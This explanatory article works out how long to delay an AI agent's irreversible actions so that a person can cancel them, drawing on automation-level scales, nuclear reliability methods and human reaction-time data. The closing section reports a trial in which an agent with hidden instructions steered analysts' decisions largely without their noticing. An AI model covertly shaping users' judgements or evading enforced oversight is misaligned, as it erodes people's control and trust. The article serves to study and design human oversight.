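# How long to delay an AI agent's action so that a person can cancel it

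## What a cancellation window is and what must happen within it

A cancellation window is an enforced delay between an AI agent committing to an action and the action taking effect, during which a person can cancel it. It suits actions that are hard to reverse, such as a payment or a public message. The window must be long enough to give the person a real chance to cancel, but if it is too long, it delays many harmless actions for the sake of a few bad ones, and users may turn it off.

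There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling outside software. An action is then a single use of one of those tools.

Suppose a shop has an agent that handles its customer mail, and the manager asks it to apologise to the 300 customers whose parcels will be late. The agent selects the shop's whole list of 5,000 customers by mistake and calls the mail tool. With a cancellation window, the mail tool holds the batch for a set time, instead of starting to send it almost at once, and shows the manager an alert with a cancel button. The window opens when the agent makes the call and closes when the first message leaves. A batch of 5,000 may take minutes to send, so if the window closed at the last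 message, the manager could cancel halfway through and still have sent a puzzling apology to 2,500 people. The mail tool, or something else outside the agent, has to enforce the delay, because an agent told to wait might not do so.

A cancellation window differs from an approval request in what happens when the person doesn't respond. When the mail tool asks for approval, it sends nothing until the manager says yes, so a manager who is at lunch holds up the batch. With a window, the action normally proceeds if nobody responds, so the 5,000 emails go out if the window ends while the manager is at lunch. (The system's expiry rule determines what it does when the time ends with no answer, and other rules are possible.) Approval delays every harmless action for as long as the person takes to answer. A window adds a fixed, known delay, but a person who is slow or away bears the risk of not cancelling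 in time. Length therefore matters especially for windows, since an approval request doesn't need a time limit.

### The veto in the 1978 scale of automation

The idea is decades older than AI agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. It set out ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything (level 1) to a computer that does everything and ignores the person (level 10). Approval requests correspond to level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. Cancellation windows correspond to level 6, where the computer goes ahead unless the human stops it. At level 7, the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards.

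Level 6 of the Sheridan-Verplank scale is best known for giving the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints that wording as part of the scale, but it comes from a condensed list that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) goes back to the original three-page table from 1978, in which the computer selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it".

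The two versions set different standards. The later wording, "restricted time", requires only a delay that ends, while the original, "plenty of time to stop it", requires that a person be able to finish stopping the action before the delay ends. A ten-second hold on the shop's email meets the later standard, but whether it meets the original depends on how long a manager takes to find out that 5,000 is the wrong number. The original standard is more demanding and a better test of a safeguard, but it doesn't specify how much time is plenty.

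Johnson and colleagues also found that the original table leaves out stopping. It breaks each level down into functions that either the human or the computer performs, such as selecting, approving or starting an action, but none of these is stopping the action, even though level 6 depends on the person being able to do so. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give a similar list of the table's functions (gets, selects, starts, approves, tells), also without a stop. Johnson and colleagues add that informing someone in plenty of time implies that the person is already following the computer's work, at least to some extent. That may be a fair assumption for a pilot or the operator of an underwater arm, but it is a poor one for a shop manager with other things to do.

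The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but an agent may take hundreds of steps in an afternoon and so present a person with many cancellation windows. Shneiderman objects to the table's scale for a different reason. He calls it "mind-limiting" because it treats human control and automation as two ends of one line, when a good design might have plenty of both. A cancellation window is meant to provide both by letting the agent do all the work while the person keeps the power to stop it. This works only if the person can cancel before the time runs out.

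### The chain from alert to cancelled action

For the manager to stop the email, six things have to happen, in this order.

1. The system sends an alert. This link is technical. If the clock starts when the agent calls the mail tool, but the alert software sends its messages in batches, the wait for the next batch comes out of the window.
2. The network and the manager's device deliver the alert. This is technical as well, though the manager's habits affect it, since a muted phone receives the alert and makes no sound.
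3. The manager notices it. This is the first human link. It requires someone to be near the device and to pick this alert out from all the others.
4. The manager understands the action and judges it. Here the manager reads the alert, recalls the original request and compares the two. The apology itself is fine. The mistake is in the number of recipients, and an alert that shows only the subject line and the text gives the manager nothing to catch it with.
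5. The manager gives the cancel command. This link is human too, but the design of the control decides much of its length. A button inside the alert takes one tap, while a control inside an administration page may need a login first.
6. The system stops the action. The last link is technical: the command travels back, and the mail tool has to drop the batch before the first message leaves.

Each step must finish before the next can begin, so their times add up. Suppose the window lasts 60 seconds, the alert takes 8 seconds to reach the manager's phone, and the mail tool takes 2 seconds to act on a cancel command. The manager then has 50 seconds to respond, whatever the countdown on the screen shows. An engineer can time the technical steps on the actual system and often shorten them. This is harder for the human steps, because their times vary with the person, the message and the time of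 day.

The way agents work probably weakens the fourth link most. Someone who has written an email and chosen its recipients already knows what it is for. The manager in the example did neither, and has to work the situation out from the alert. Kaber and Endsley describe operators in factories and cockpits who watch what a computer does and only agree or disagree with it, and call them passive information processors. They report that operators outside the control loop are often slower to respond when something goes wrong than operators who are actively controlling the system, and may not know what to do once they have noticed. In Kaber and Endsley's own ten-level scale, the level called supervisory control has the computer generate the options, choose among them and carry out the choice. The person only shares in the monitoring, which is about what a cancellation window leaves to the manager.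 These problems may well be smaller with a mail alert, which is simpler than a refinery and involves no plant to bring back under control, but there is little reason to expect them to disappear.

The required time is how long a person needs, from when the window opens, to notice, understand, decide and cancel. It varies from case to case and includes any delay in the alert. In a given case, the window is long enough if it is longer than the required time plus the time the system needs to stop the action.

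Even a long window can fail for three reasons, and a somewhat longer delay helps only with the third. First, the manager may be out, with nobody else able to cancel. The attendance is the share of windows during which someone able to cancel is present or can be reached. Second, the manager may read the alert carefully and see nothing wrong. The detection rate is the share of bad actions that a person who is present recognises as bad, however long the window. Third, the manager may notice the mistake but cancel just after the first messages have gone. The late rate is the share of cases in which a person who is present and notices the mistake still cancels too late.

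### Why the question arises now

People increasingly let agents act without asking first, and Anthropic's study has some of the better figures on this. It uses data from late 2025 to early 2026 on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on its API, which other firms use to build Claude into their products.

When nothing enforces a delay, the agent's working speed determines how long a person has to step in. In Claude Code, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. An action in the middle of a turn happens even sooner. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and has since fallen slightly. Few people will watch for that long, so there may be nobody watching when the agent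 acts.

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, which is level 5 of the old scale. Users can turn this off, and they do so more often as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Full auto-approve is close to level 7, because the agent acts at once and the user can only interrupt it. Users who switch to it skip the veto level between the two. Part of the rise may come from people changing a default they never liked.

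Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which seems reasonable. The figures are weaker evidence that people catch dangerous actions in time. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. The figures also leave out turns that someone should have interrupted but didn't, so we can't calculate a detection rate or a late rate from them.

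Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its API and found that 0.8% of them (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a system held only those calls, for a full minute each, the average delay over all calls would be only about half a second. The 0.8% figure should be treated with caution, because Claude made the classifications and the company could not inspect the underlying data by hand. Nearly half of the calls also came from software engineering, where one task can involve many small edits to files, so an agent that mostly writes to customers would presumably have a much higher share. The system would also have to identify the irreversible calls before carrying them out.

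In the same sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, an estimate Anthropic treats as an upper limit. The figure fell from 87% for the simplest goals to 67% for highly complex ones. In a later analysis of Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

*Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, November 2026) proposes adjusting when and how an agent proceeds so that developers get a real chance to oversee it. In its example, an agent picks a software component and builds several other parts on top of it before anyone looks, so a change of mind then means a lot of rework. But a developer who steps in earlier may not yet have enough information to judge. The paper argues that oversight needs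 both sufficient information and the opportunity to influence the decision. For the shop manager, these correspond to the fourth and fifth links of the chain.

The second of Reichel and colleagues' three research questions is how the timing of an intervention affects oversight. They plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before consequential decisions and review after the fact, but they give no durations. They review 20 sources on why people choose to slow down software development, and conclude from them that nobody can fix in advance an amount of time that is sufficient for every situation. That may be right for developers, who can renegotiate their pace as they go, but the shop has to set a delay in its mail tool before the first batch arrives.

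## How to compute a delay from the spread of response times

To set that delay, the shop has to estimate how often a given length would let the manager stop a bad batch. That chance is the product of the attendance, the detection rate and the share of cancellations that arrive in time:

chance of cancelling a bad action = attendance × detection rate × F(D)

D is the delay, excluding the 2 seconds the mail tool takes to stop a batch, so a 60-second window gives a D of 58 seconds. F(D) is the share of required times no longer than D, and the late rate is 1 − F(D).

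Suppose the manager can be reached during 90% of windows and recognises 80% of bad batches, and 58 seconds is enough in 96% of cases. The chance of cancelling a bad batch is then 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.96, or about 69%. Lengthening D usually raises only the last factor, so it can bring this chance to at most 72%. A delay long enough for an absent manager to return also raises the first factor. For example, a manager who comes back from lunch after 40 minutes can still use a one-hour window.

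The formula is exact if the shop measures recognition only on bad actions that arrived while someone was present, and speed only on those that the person recognised. In practice the three figures often come from separate measurements. Multiplying them then assumes that presence, recognition and speed are independent, and this assumption can be wrong in several ways.

- The agent may make most of its mistakes on overnight jobs. Attendance over all windows could be 90% while attendance for bad actions is far lower.
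- The manager may sometimes skim. Say that half the time the manager skims, recognises 40% of bad batches and is in time in 99% of cases, and that the other half the manager reads carefully, recognises 90% and is in time in 60%. The averages are 65% and 80%, and their product is 52%. The true figure is 47%.
- Some mistakes may be obvious, and so both easier to recognise and quicker to act on. The product of the averages is then too low.

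### Why the average is the wrong length

A response can't take less than zero seconds, but it can take a very long time, for instance if the phone is in another room. Response times therefore tend to bunch at the short end with a long tail of slow cases. A common model for this is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. It needs two numbers, the median m and the standard deviation of the logarithms, σ, which measures the spread:

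- mean = m × e^(σ²/2)
- percentile = m × e^(zσ), where z is 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 2.326 for the 99th
- F(D) = Φ(ln(D/m)/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x

With a median of 10 seconds and a σ of 1, the mean response time is 16.5 seconds, the 95th percentile is 52 seconds and the 99th is 102 seconds. A delay set at the mean is too short in 31% of cases, and one set at the median is too short in half of them. The mean also doesn't show that extra time helps less as the delay grows. Going from 30 to 60 seconds cuts the share of responses that come too late from about 14% to under 4%, while going from 60 to 120 seconds only cuts it to about 0.7%.

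Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) report in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that nuclear plant analysts also typically use a single figure for the time a crew needs, which may be a mean, a maximum or a 95th percentile. They argue that this can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions. A 95th percentile is a much better basis for a delay than a mean, but it doesn't show how long the slowest 5% of responses take.

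The simplest way to set a delay is to choose an acceptable late rate and read off the matching percentile. With the numbers above, a late rate of 5% requires a D of 52 seconds, which means a window of 54 seconds if the mail tool takes 2 seconds to stop. The shop could also start from the share of bad batches it wants to cancel. To cancel 70% with attendance at 90% and detection at 80%, F(D) has to be 0.70/0.72, or 97%, which requires a D of 68 seconds. No D can achieve a target of 75%, because F(D) would have to exceed 1.

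### How to combine the steps

The shop may have separate timings for each step, such as how long the manager takes to notice an alert and how long to read and judge it. The percentiles of the steps don't add up to the percentile of the total. Suppose noticing and deciding each have a median of 10 seconds and a σ of 1, and are independent. Adding their 95th percentiles gives 104 seconds, but the 95th percentile of the total is only about 86 seconds, because a manager who is slow to notice usually isn't also slow to decide. Adding the medians instead underestimates the median total, because the total exceeds 20 seconds in about 61% of cases.

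A simulation solves this, and a spreadsheet can run one.

1. Draw a random time for each step from the measured times, or from a curve fitted to them.
2. Add the draws together, along with any fixed technical delays.
3. Repeat this many times, say 100,000.
4. Sort the totals and read off the percentile that matches the acceptable late rate.

If the alert takes 8 seconds to arrive and the mail tool takes 2 seconds to stop, the window in this example is about 96 seconds.

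Drawing each step's time separately assumes that the two times are unrelated. But if the manager is driving, both noticing and deciding will be slow. If the two times rise and fall together perfectly, their 95th percentiles add, and the 95th percentile of the total is 104 seconds. In real cases, it is probably between 86 and 104 seconds. If the shop has recorded both steps for each test, it can preserve the connection by drawing both times from the same test.

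### Required and available time in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have worked for decades on a similar problem, in which a crew must understand an alarm and act before the plant passes a safety limit. Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people fail at such tasks, compares the time the crew needs with the time available.

An early method is the human cognitive reliability (HCR) correlation, which G. W. Hannaman and colleagues developed in 1984 using data from plant simulators. The analyst divides the available time T by the crew's median time, M, and finds the chance of no response from a curve. There are separate curves for practised skills, for following rules and for reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The curve for practised skills is

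chance of no response = exp(−[((T/M) − 0.7)/0.407]^1.2)

In one worked example, a crew has about 79 seconds to shut down a reactor by hand after the automatic shutdown fails. The median response time is 25 seconds, which the analyst raises by 28%, to 32 seconds, to account for stress. The chance that the crew doesn't respond in time is then about 0.3%.

The result is very sensitive to its inputs. If the median were 40 seconds instead of 32, the chance of no response within 79 seconds would be about 2%, nearly seven times as high. The spread matters even more, since a lognormal distribution with a median of 32 seconds and a σ of 1 puts that chance at 18%. The example gives no source for its 25 seconds. HCR also uses the same curve for crews that never notice a problem and crews that respond slowly. The three-factor formula treats these failures separately because more time helps only the slow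 crews.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, later timed crews in its Operator Reliability Experiments (ORE). A revised method, HCR/ORE, uses a lognormal curve. In *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) objected that outsiders could not review the evidence for that curve because the data were proprietary. It advised against using the curve on its own and wanted analysts to run enough simulator tests at their own plants.

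The evaluation also cites a warning from EPRI's own documentation that extending the lognormal curve to long times could be "extremely optimistic". In the example with a median of 10 seconds, the formula gives a late rate of about 1 in 47,000 for a ten-minute delay. Nobody has measured that part of the tail, and at that length other failures, such as misreading the alert, will matter far more.

#### The time term in IDHEAS-ECA

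In its 2022 manual for a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC splits the chance of failure into two parts:

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pc is the chance that the crew makes an error even with enough time. It covers failures to detect, understand, decide, act or coordinate with other teams. Pt is the chance that the required time exceeds the available time. The chance of success is (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt), which is close to detection rate × F(D). The formula has no term for attendance because a control room has a crew on shift.

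The NRC calculates Pt on the assumption that the crew works at a normal pace, and counts errors caused by time pressure under Pc. A short cancellation window might also make the manager rush and miss the mistake, so a detection rate measured without a time limit could be too high for a 30-second window.

In a plant, the available time also varies because it depends on how fast a tank drains or a pressure rises. According to the manual, using a single value for it makes Pt too low. In one of the manual's examples, the required time has a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24 minutes, while the available time has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35 minutes. If both are lognormal, Pt is about 1 in 380. Fixing the available time at 30 minutes would make it about 1 in 8,000, and comparing only the medians would suggest a ten-minute margin and no risk. A cancellation window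 mostly avoids this problem because software sets its length. Alert delays still vary, but they count as part of the required time.

#### How wide the spread is

The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the required time. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared several distributions on EPRI's completion times and found that the lognormal fitted best. This finding partly answers the objection from 2006. An analyst who has only a single estimate of the median can use the manual's σ of 0.28, which puts the 95th percentile at 1.585 times the median. This σ comes from actions inside control rooms and, according to the manual, may be too optimistic for actions elsewhere.

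It may be too optimistic for short actions as well. In *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, a progress report from inside the NRC, Chang (2024) puts the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median as high as six in EPRI's data. The spread is largest for control-room actions that take less than about 20 minutes. For long actions, a ratio of two seems a reasonable upper bound. Chang also notes that the recorded times include runs in which crews made mistakes and recovered, although the method defines the required time as free of such errors. Little data comes from outside control rooms, and the NRC was still writing its guidance in October 2024.

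The choice of spread makes a large difference even when the median is 10 seconds throughout:

| Source of the spread | σ | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC manual, control-room actions | 0.28 | 10.4 s | 16 s | 19 s |
| Chang, bound for long actions | 0.42 | 10.9 s | 20 s | 27 s |
| Worked example above | 1.00 | 16.5 s | 52 s | 102 s |
| Chang, widest ratio in EPRI's data | 1.09 | 18.1 s | 60 s | 126 s |

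A manager answering a phone alert probably belongs nearer the bottom of this table than the top, because the response is short and the manager has no simulator training and is busy with other work. The NRC also measures required time from when the crew acknowledges the signal, so its figures leave out the time before someone looks at the phone. Until the shop has its own measurements, a σ of about 1 is a safer guess than 0.28.

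These methods can work on a scale of seconds. The NRC has applied the IDHEAS-ECA time term to a scenario in which a worker in a confined space has 60 seconds to see a hazard and flee. But estimates from one setting may not apply in another. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2024) draws on experiments with Japanese reactor operators and cautions that time-based estimates depend on the accident scenario and the type of crew.

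### Fixed minimum times for operators

Some nuclear rules set a minimum time instead of calculating one. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that a plant should need no human action for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts, and that faults that develop faster should trigger automatic protection. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives example minimums of 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant.

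Even a fixed time needs a starting point. Western European regulators count the 30 minutes from the event, whereas ONR counts from when the operator receives the signal. For a cancellation window, the difference between these two starting points is the alert delay.

ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes doesn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule is based on the view that crews are most likely to make errors just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. Designers therefore have to build systems that can cope without the crew for that long. If analysis shows that the crew needs more than 30 minutes to get ready, the longer time applies. The figure is a design margin for complex plants, so it would be a mistake to use it for an email tool as if it were a measured human response time.

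The guide allows shorter times in some cases, such as for a crane driver who is already engaged in the task, can easily recognise the few possible faults and always responds by stopping the crane. The shop manager's action is also simple, but the manager is not already following the task and has to decide whether 5,000 recipients is wrong, so a crane driver's response time would be too short. ONR adds that time is never the only influence on how well an operator performs, and may not be the main one.

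American standards began with a similar approach. ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set criteria for minimum response times, which determined whether designers could leave an action to an operator or had to automate it. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes these criteria as simple timing requirements with conservative margins for preliminary design. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), also covers how to calculate and validate the times. A fixed minimum is useful before any data exist, but the shop can collect data by testing its own manager.

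### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the shop plants 30 bad batches, the manager recognises every one, and all 30 cancellations arrive in time. The true late rate could still be about 10%. If that rate is p, the chance of no late response in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is 10% for 30 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

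If no response is late in n trials, the shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the late rate is below about 3/n. With 30 trials, that bound is 10%. Lowering it to 5% takes about 60 trials, to 1% about 300, and to 0.1% about 3,000. A single late response raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which is 1.6% for 300 trials.

Only trials in which the manager was present and recognised the mistake count towards the late rate. If the manager recognises half of the planted mistakes, the shop has to plant about 600 to get 300 usable trials. The trials also have to resemble real use, because a manager who expects a test will probably respond faster than usual. The shop also learns little about a slower colleague from 300 trials with one manager.

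The same arithmetic can be used to choose a delay without assuming a lognormal or any other curve. If the shop records 59 independent required times and uses the longest as its delay, it can be 95% confident that the delay is long enough in at least 95% of cases. The drawback is a longer wait. For lognormal times with a median of 10 seconds and a σ of 1, the longest of 59 is typically around 97 seconds, nearly twice the true 95th percentile of 52 seconds.

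This kind of bound suits a safety claim but is a poor estimate to use in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. If the shop put 95% worst cases for attendance, detection and lateness into the formula, the result would be much more pessimistic than a 95% worst case for the whole. Such bounds also distort comparisons, because a design tested 30 times looks ten times worse than one tested 300 times, even if neither has ever failed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that these bounds can lead to poor decisions, and recommends using a full probability distribution that reflects all existing knowledge.

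### Balancing the wait against the loss

Instead of choosing an acceptable late rate, the shop can derive the delay from costs, using its best estimates rather than upper bounds. Let b be the share of actions that are bad, L the loss when one goes through, and c the cost of holding an action for one more second. At a delay of D seconds, an extra second costs c per action and saves about b × L × attendance × detection rate × f(D), where f(D) is the share of required times that fall within that second. The best delay is the one at which the saving has fallen to c, provided the window as a whole saves more than it costs. Suppose 1 batch in 1,000 is bad, a bad batch costs $10,000, each second of waiting costs 1 cent, attendance is 90% and detection is 80%. If the required times have a median of 10 seconds and a σ of 1, the best D is about 59 seconds. If a bad batch costs only $1,000, the best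 D falls to about 21 seconds, so a tenfold drop in the loss cuts the delay by less than two-thirds. Lower attendance also shortens the best delay, to about 46 seconds at 45%, because every batch still has to wait but a person is present for fewer of them.

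## How long an attentive person takes to react, read and decide

If the shop manager is already looking at the screen when the alert appears, they need time to react to it, read it, recall the original request, decide whether to cancel, and press the button. Reacting and pressing the button together take a second or two. Reading even a short notice takes about ten seconds, and the time needed to decide varies the most.

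### Simple and choice reactions

Simple reaction time is how long someone takes to give a known response to a signal they expect. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured it in 1,469 New Zealand adults aged 18 to 65. A bull's eye appeared on the screen every 1 to 1.8 seconds, and participants clicked a mouse as soon as they saw it. They took 231 milliseconds on average, about 18 of which came from the screen and the mouse. Reaction time rose by only about half a millisecond per year of age. Other large studies report averages as high as almost 400 milliseconds, perhaps partly because ordinary computers can add up to 100 milliseconds of delay.

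Each person's times also varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds. *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue*, a study of vision in simulated weightlessness, found that even these very short times have the long tail of slow responses described in section 2. It suggests that distraction, tiredness or loss of attention may cause the slowest responses.

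Laboratory averages can leave out some slow responses. Woods and colleagues counted only responses between 110 and 1,000 milliseconds, and about 3% of the signals got no response in that range. Participants had probably clicked too early in some of these cases, and may have responded late or not at all in others. A response after two seconds is still useful in a cancellation window, so a test of the manager should record slow responses too.

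When a person has to choose between several responses, the reaction takes longer. Hick's law, which the psychologist W. E. Hick published in 1952, describes how the mean time grows with the number of equally likely alternatives, N. Its common modern form is

mean reaction time = T₀ + a × log₂(N)

T₀ covers the parts that don't depend on the choice, such as seeing the signal and moving a finger. Each doubling of the number of choices, N, adds a time a, typically about 0.15 seconds. Responding to an alert with eight buttons should therefore take about 0.3 seconds longer than responding to one with two, not counting the time to read the labels.

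Hick's own formula was a × log₂(N + 1). *Information Theory and Cognition* explains that the 1 stands for the possibility that no signal appears. Hick drew on Merkel's 1885 experiments, in which subjects rested their fingers on ten keys and raised the finger that matched the numeral they saw. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* notes that the number of alternatives may have no detectable effect on reaction time when responses are simple or very well practised.

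The law applies when people already know which response each signal calls for. It can predict how long the manager takes to pick a button, but not how long it takes to work out whether 5,000 recipients is too many.

### Unexpected signals

Participants in reaction-time experiments are waiting for the signal, whereas the manager may have gone weeks without a bad batch. In *Rate of Initial Recovery and Subsequent Radar Monitoring Performance*, Thackray and Touchstone (1983) had 30 students watch a simulated air traffic control display until a noise signalled that the radar had failed. The students then had to press keys that matched a series of numbers. The noise was startling for some (104 decibels) and only surprising for the rest (67 decibels). Comparing their results with other studies, Thackray and Touchstone concluded that a simple first response to an unexpected event takes about 1 to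 3 seconds, whether or not the event is startling. That is roughly four to thirteen times the average that Woods and colleagues measured.

In an earlier experiment, people had to press a button when they heard a pistol shot. Their mean reaction time was about 0.95 seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.13 to 3.26 seconds.

Clear thinking takes longer to return. The startled students made more errors than the others during the first minute after the noise, and an earlier study found that people were worse at mental subtraction for 30 seconds after a startle. Thackray and Touchstone estimate that a startle may impair clear thinking for about 30 to 60 seconds. An alarm loud enough to startle the manager could therefore affect judgement for most of a one-minute window, which is a reason to use a quieter alert. Most phone notifications are already quiet enough.

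Surprise can cause problems even without a startle. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, put 20 airline pilots through the same simulated stall twice. The pilots knew the stall was coming in one run, but in the other they believed they were about to judge a simulated sensory illusion. They had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. Landman and colleagues explain that a surprised person has to replace a mistaken idea of the situation before they can choose the right procedure. The surprise run also drew the pilots' eyes away from their instruments, so distraction may account for part of the difference. The manager could be both surprised and distracted, since the alert may arrive in the middle of other work.

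Figures for how much surprise slows people down are rough. Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* describes a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. In Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, David Woods of Ohio State University estimates that a 5-to-10-second response in a simulator might take twice as long in real flight. Neither comparison involves office work, but if the shop has timed its manager only in announced drills, doubling those times seems reasonable until it can run unannounced ones.

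### Reading a notice or a code change

Here is a 40-word notice for the shop's bad batch:

> The support agent is about to email 5,000 customers to apologise for late parcels. The first message leaves in 60 seconds unless you press Cancel, which stops the whole batch.

Brysbaert (*How many words do we read per minute?*, 2019) combined 190 studies with more than 18,000 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute. At that speed, the notice takes about 10 seconds to read. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute, so they need 8 to 14 seconds. Older adults and people reading English as a second language are slower. Brysbaert considers the often-quoted speed of 300 words per minute too high for an average reader.

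These speeds are for ordinary reading, whereas the manager is looking for a mistake. Brysbaert also reviews older tests closer to this task, in which students read short paragraphs and marked a word that didn't fit. They read just over 300 words per minute with very easy texts. With harder texts, they read 212 words per minute in one test, while in another the speed was 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At 130 words per minute, reading the notice takes about 18 seconds. This is probably a cautious figure for a native speaker, because the notice is simpler than a college textbook.

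A manager who gets through the notice in 4 seconds is scanning it for particular words, at about 600 words per minute. Scanning can be enough if the manager already knows to look for the number of recipients. In this notice, that number is the eighth word, which an average reader reaches after 2 seconds. If the notice began with the full text of a 150-word apology, the same reader would take about 40 seconds to reach the number.

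Differences in reading speed alone can't explain the long tails in section 2's examples. Someone who reads 175 words per minute takes only about 1.4 times as long as the average reader, but in some nuclear industry data the 95th percentile of response times was six times the median. Most of that spread must come from other causes, such as distraction, rereading or difficulty in deciding.

Code takes much longer to check. If a 100-line change has about eight words on each line, reading it at the speed of ordinary prose would take over 3 minutes. Careful inspection is slower because the reader has to work out what each line does and how it affects the rest of the program. Common guidelines for code inspection recommend about 150 to 500 lines an hour, so 100 lines would take 12 to 40 minutes. These rates are for finding defects in general, and a developer looking for one particular problem,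 such as a deleted table, could be faster. Even so, a one-minute delay would give the developer time to check a summary of the change, but not the code itself.

The amount of material is a problem outside programming too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. In practice, people can read only some of this output, and an alert has to select it for them.

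### Recalling the original request

To see that 5,000 is wrong, the manager has to remember asking for an apology to be sent to 300 customers. If the manager made the request an hour ago and has since moved on to invoices, remembering it takes some effort. Psychologists call the time between returning to a task and taking the first action on it the resumption lag. It is usually a few seconds in simple laboratory tasks, but programmers returning to complicated work can take minutes.

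The manager's case is easier than the programmer's in one respect, because the manager needs only one fact from the earlier task and doesn't have to continue it. But it has to be the right fact, and a manager who remembers only "the customers with late parcels" has no number to compare 5,000 with.

The alert can avoid most of this by repeating the request. A 20-word request takes about 5 seconds to read at the average speed, or about 9 seconds at the slowest speed in the error-finding tests, and reading it replaces a step that might take much longer or fail. This helps only if the request contained the number. If the manager wrote "apologise to everyone whose parcel is late", they would still need to know, or look up, how many parcels are late.

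### Deciding whether to cancel

Understanding an alert and deciding what to do about it are separate steps. The manager may understand that the agent is about to write to 5,000 people, but still wonder whether a problem at the warehouse has delayed more parcels since the morning. To find out, the manager might have to open the order system or call a colleague.

In UK Atomic Energy Authority experiments summarised by Thackray and Touchstone, operators missed time limits more often when they had to judge a fault than when they only had to respond to a warning light. Given 4 seconds to respond to the light, they took about 1 second on average and missed the limit about once in 1,000 times. In simulated plant faults, they had to judge whether a fault was beyond control and the plant needed to shut down, and they missed the limit in 18% of cases on average. Their responses took 87% of the allowed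 time on average across the faults, but 2.6 times the allowed time for the slowest fault. Thackray and Touchstone attribute the higher failure rate to the time operators needed for that judgement. The allowed times also differed between the experiments, so the comparison doesn't exactly measure the effect of deciding.

The manager has an advantage over the reactor operators, because shutting down a plant is expensive, while cancelling a batch of emails usually means only that the agent has to prepare it again. If the shop tells its managers to cancel whenever they are in doubt, they can check the orders afterwards instead of having to settle whether 5,000 is wrong before the window closes. They will also cancel some good batches. This policy works less well for urgent actions, where a mistaken cancellation does harm.

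#### The trial with professional analysts

People may also accept an agent's choice without really making the decision themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) described a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. In a task that took about an hour, they used Claude Code to estimate the effect of an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

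The analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. The analysts didn't know that a coin flip had determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

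The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that the agent also persuaded many analysts to abandon a position they had already taken. When the analysts later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

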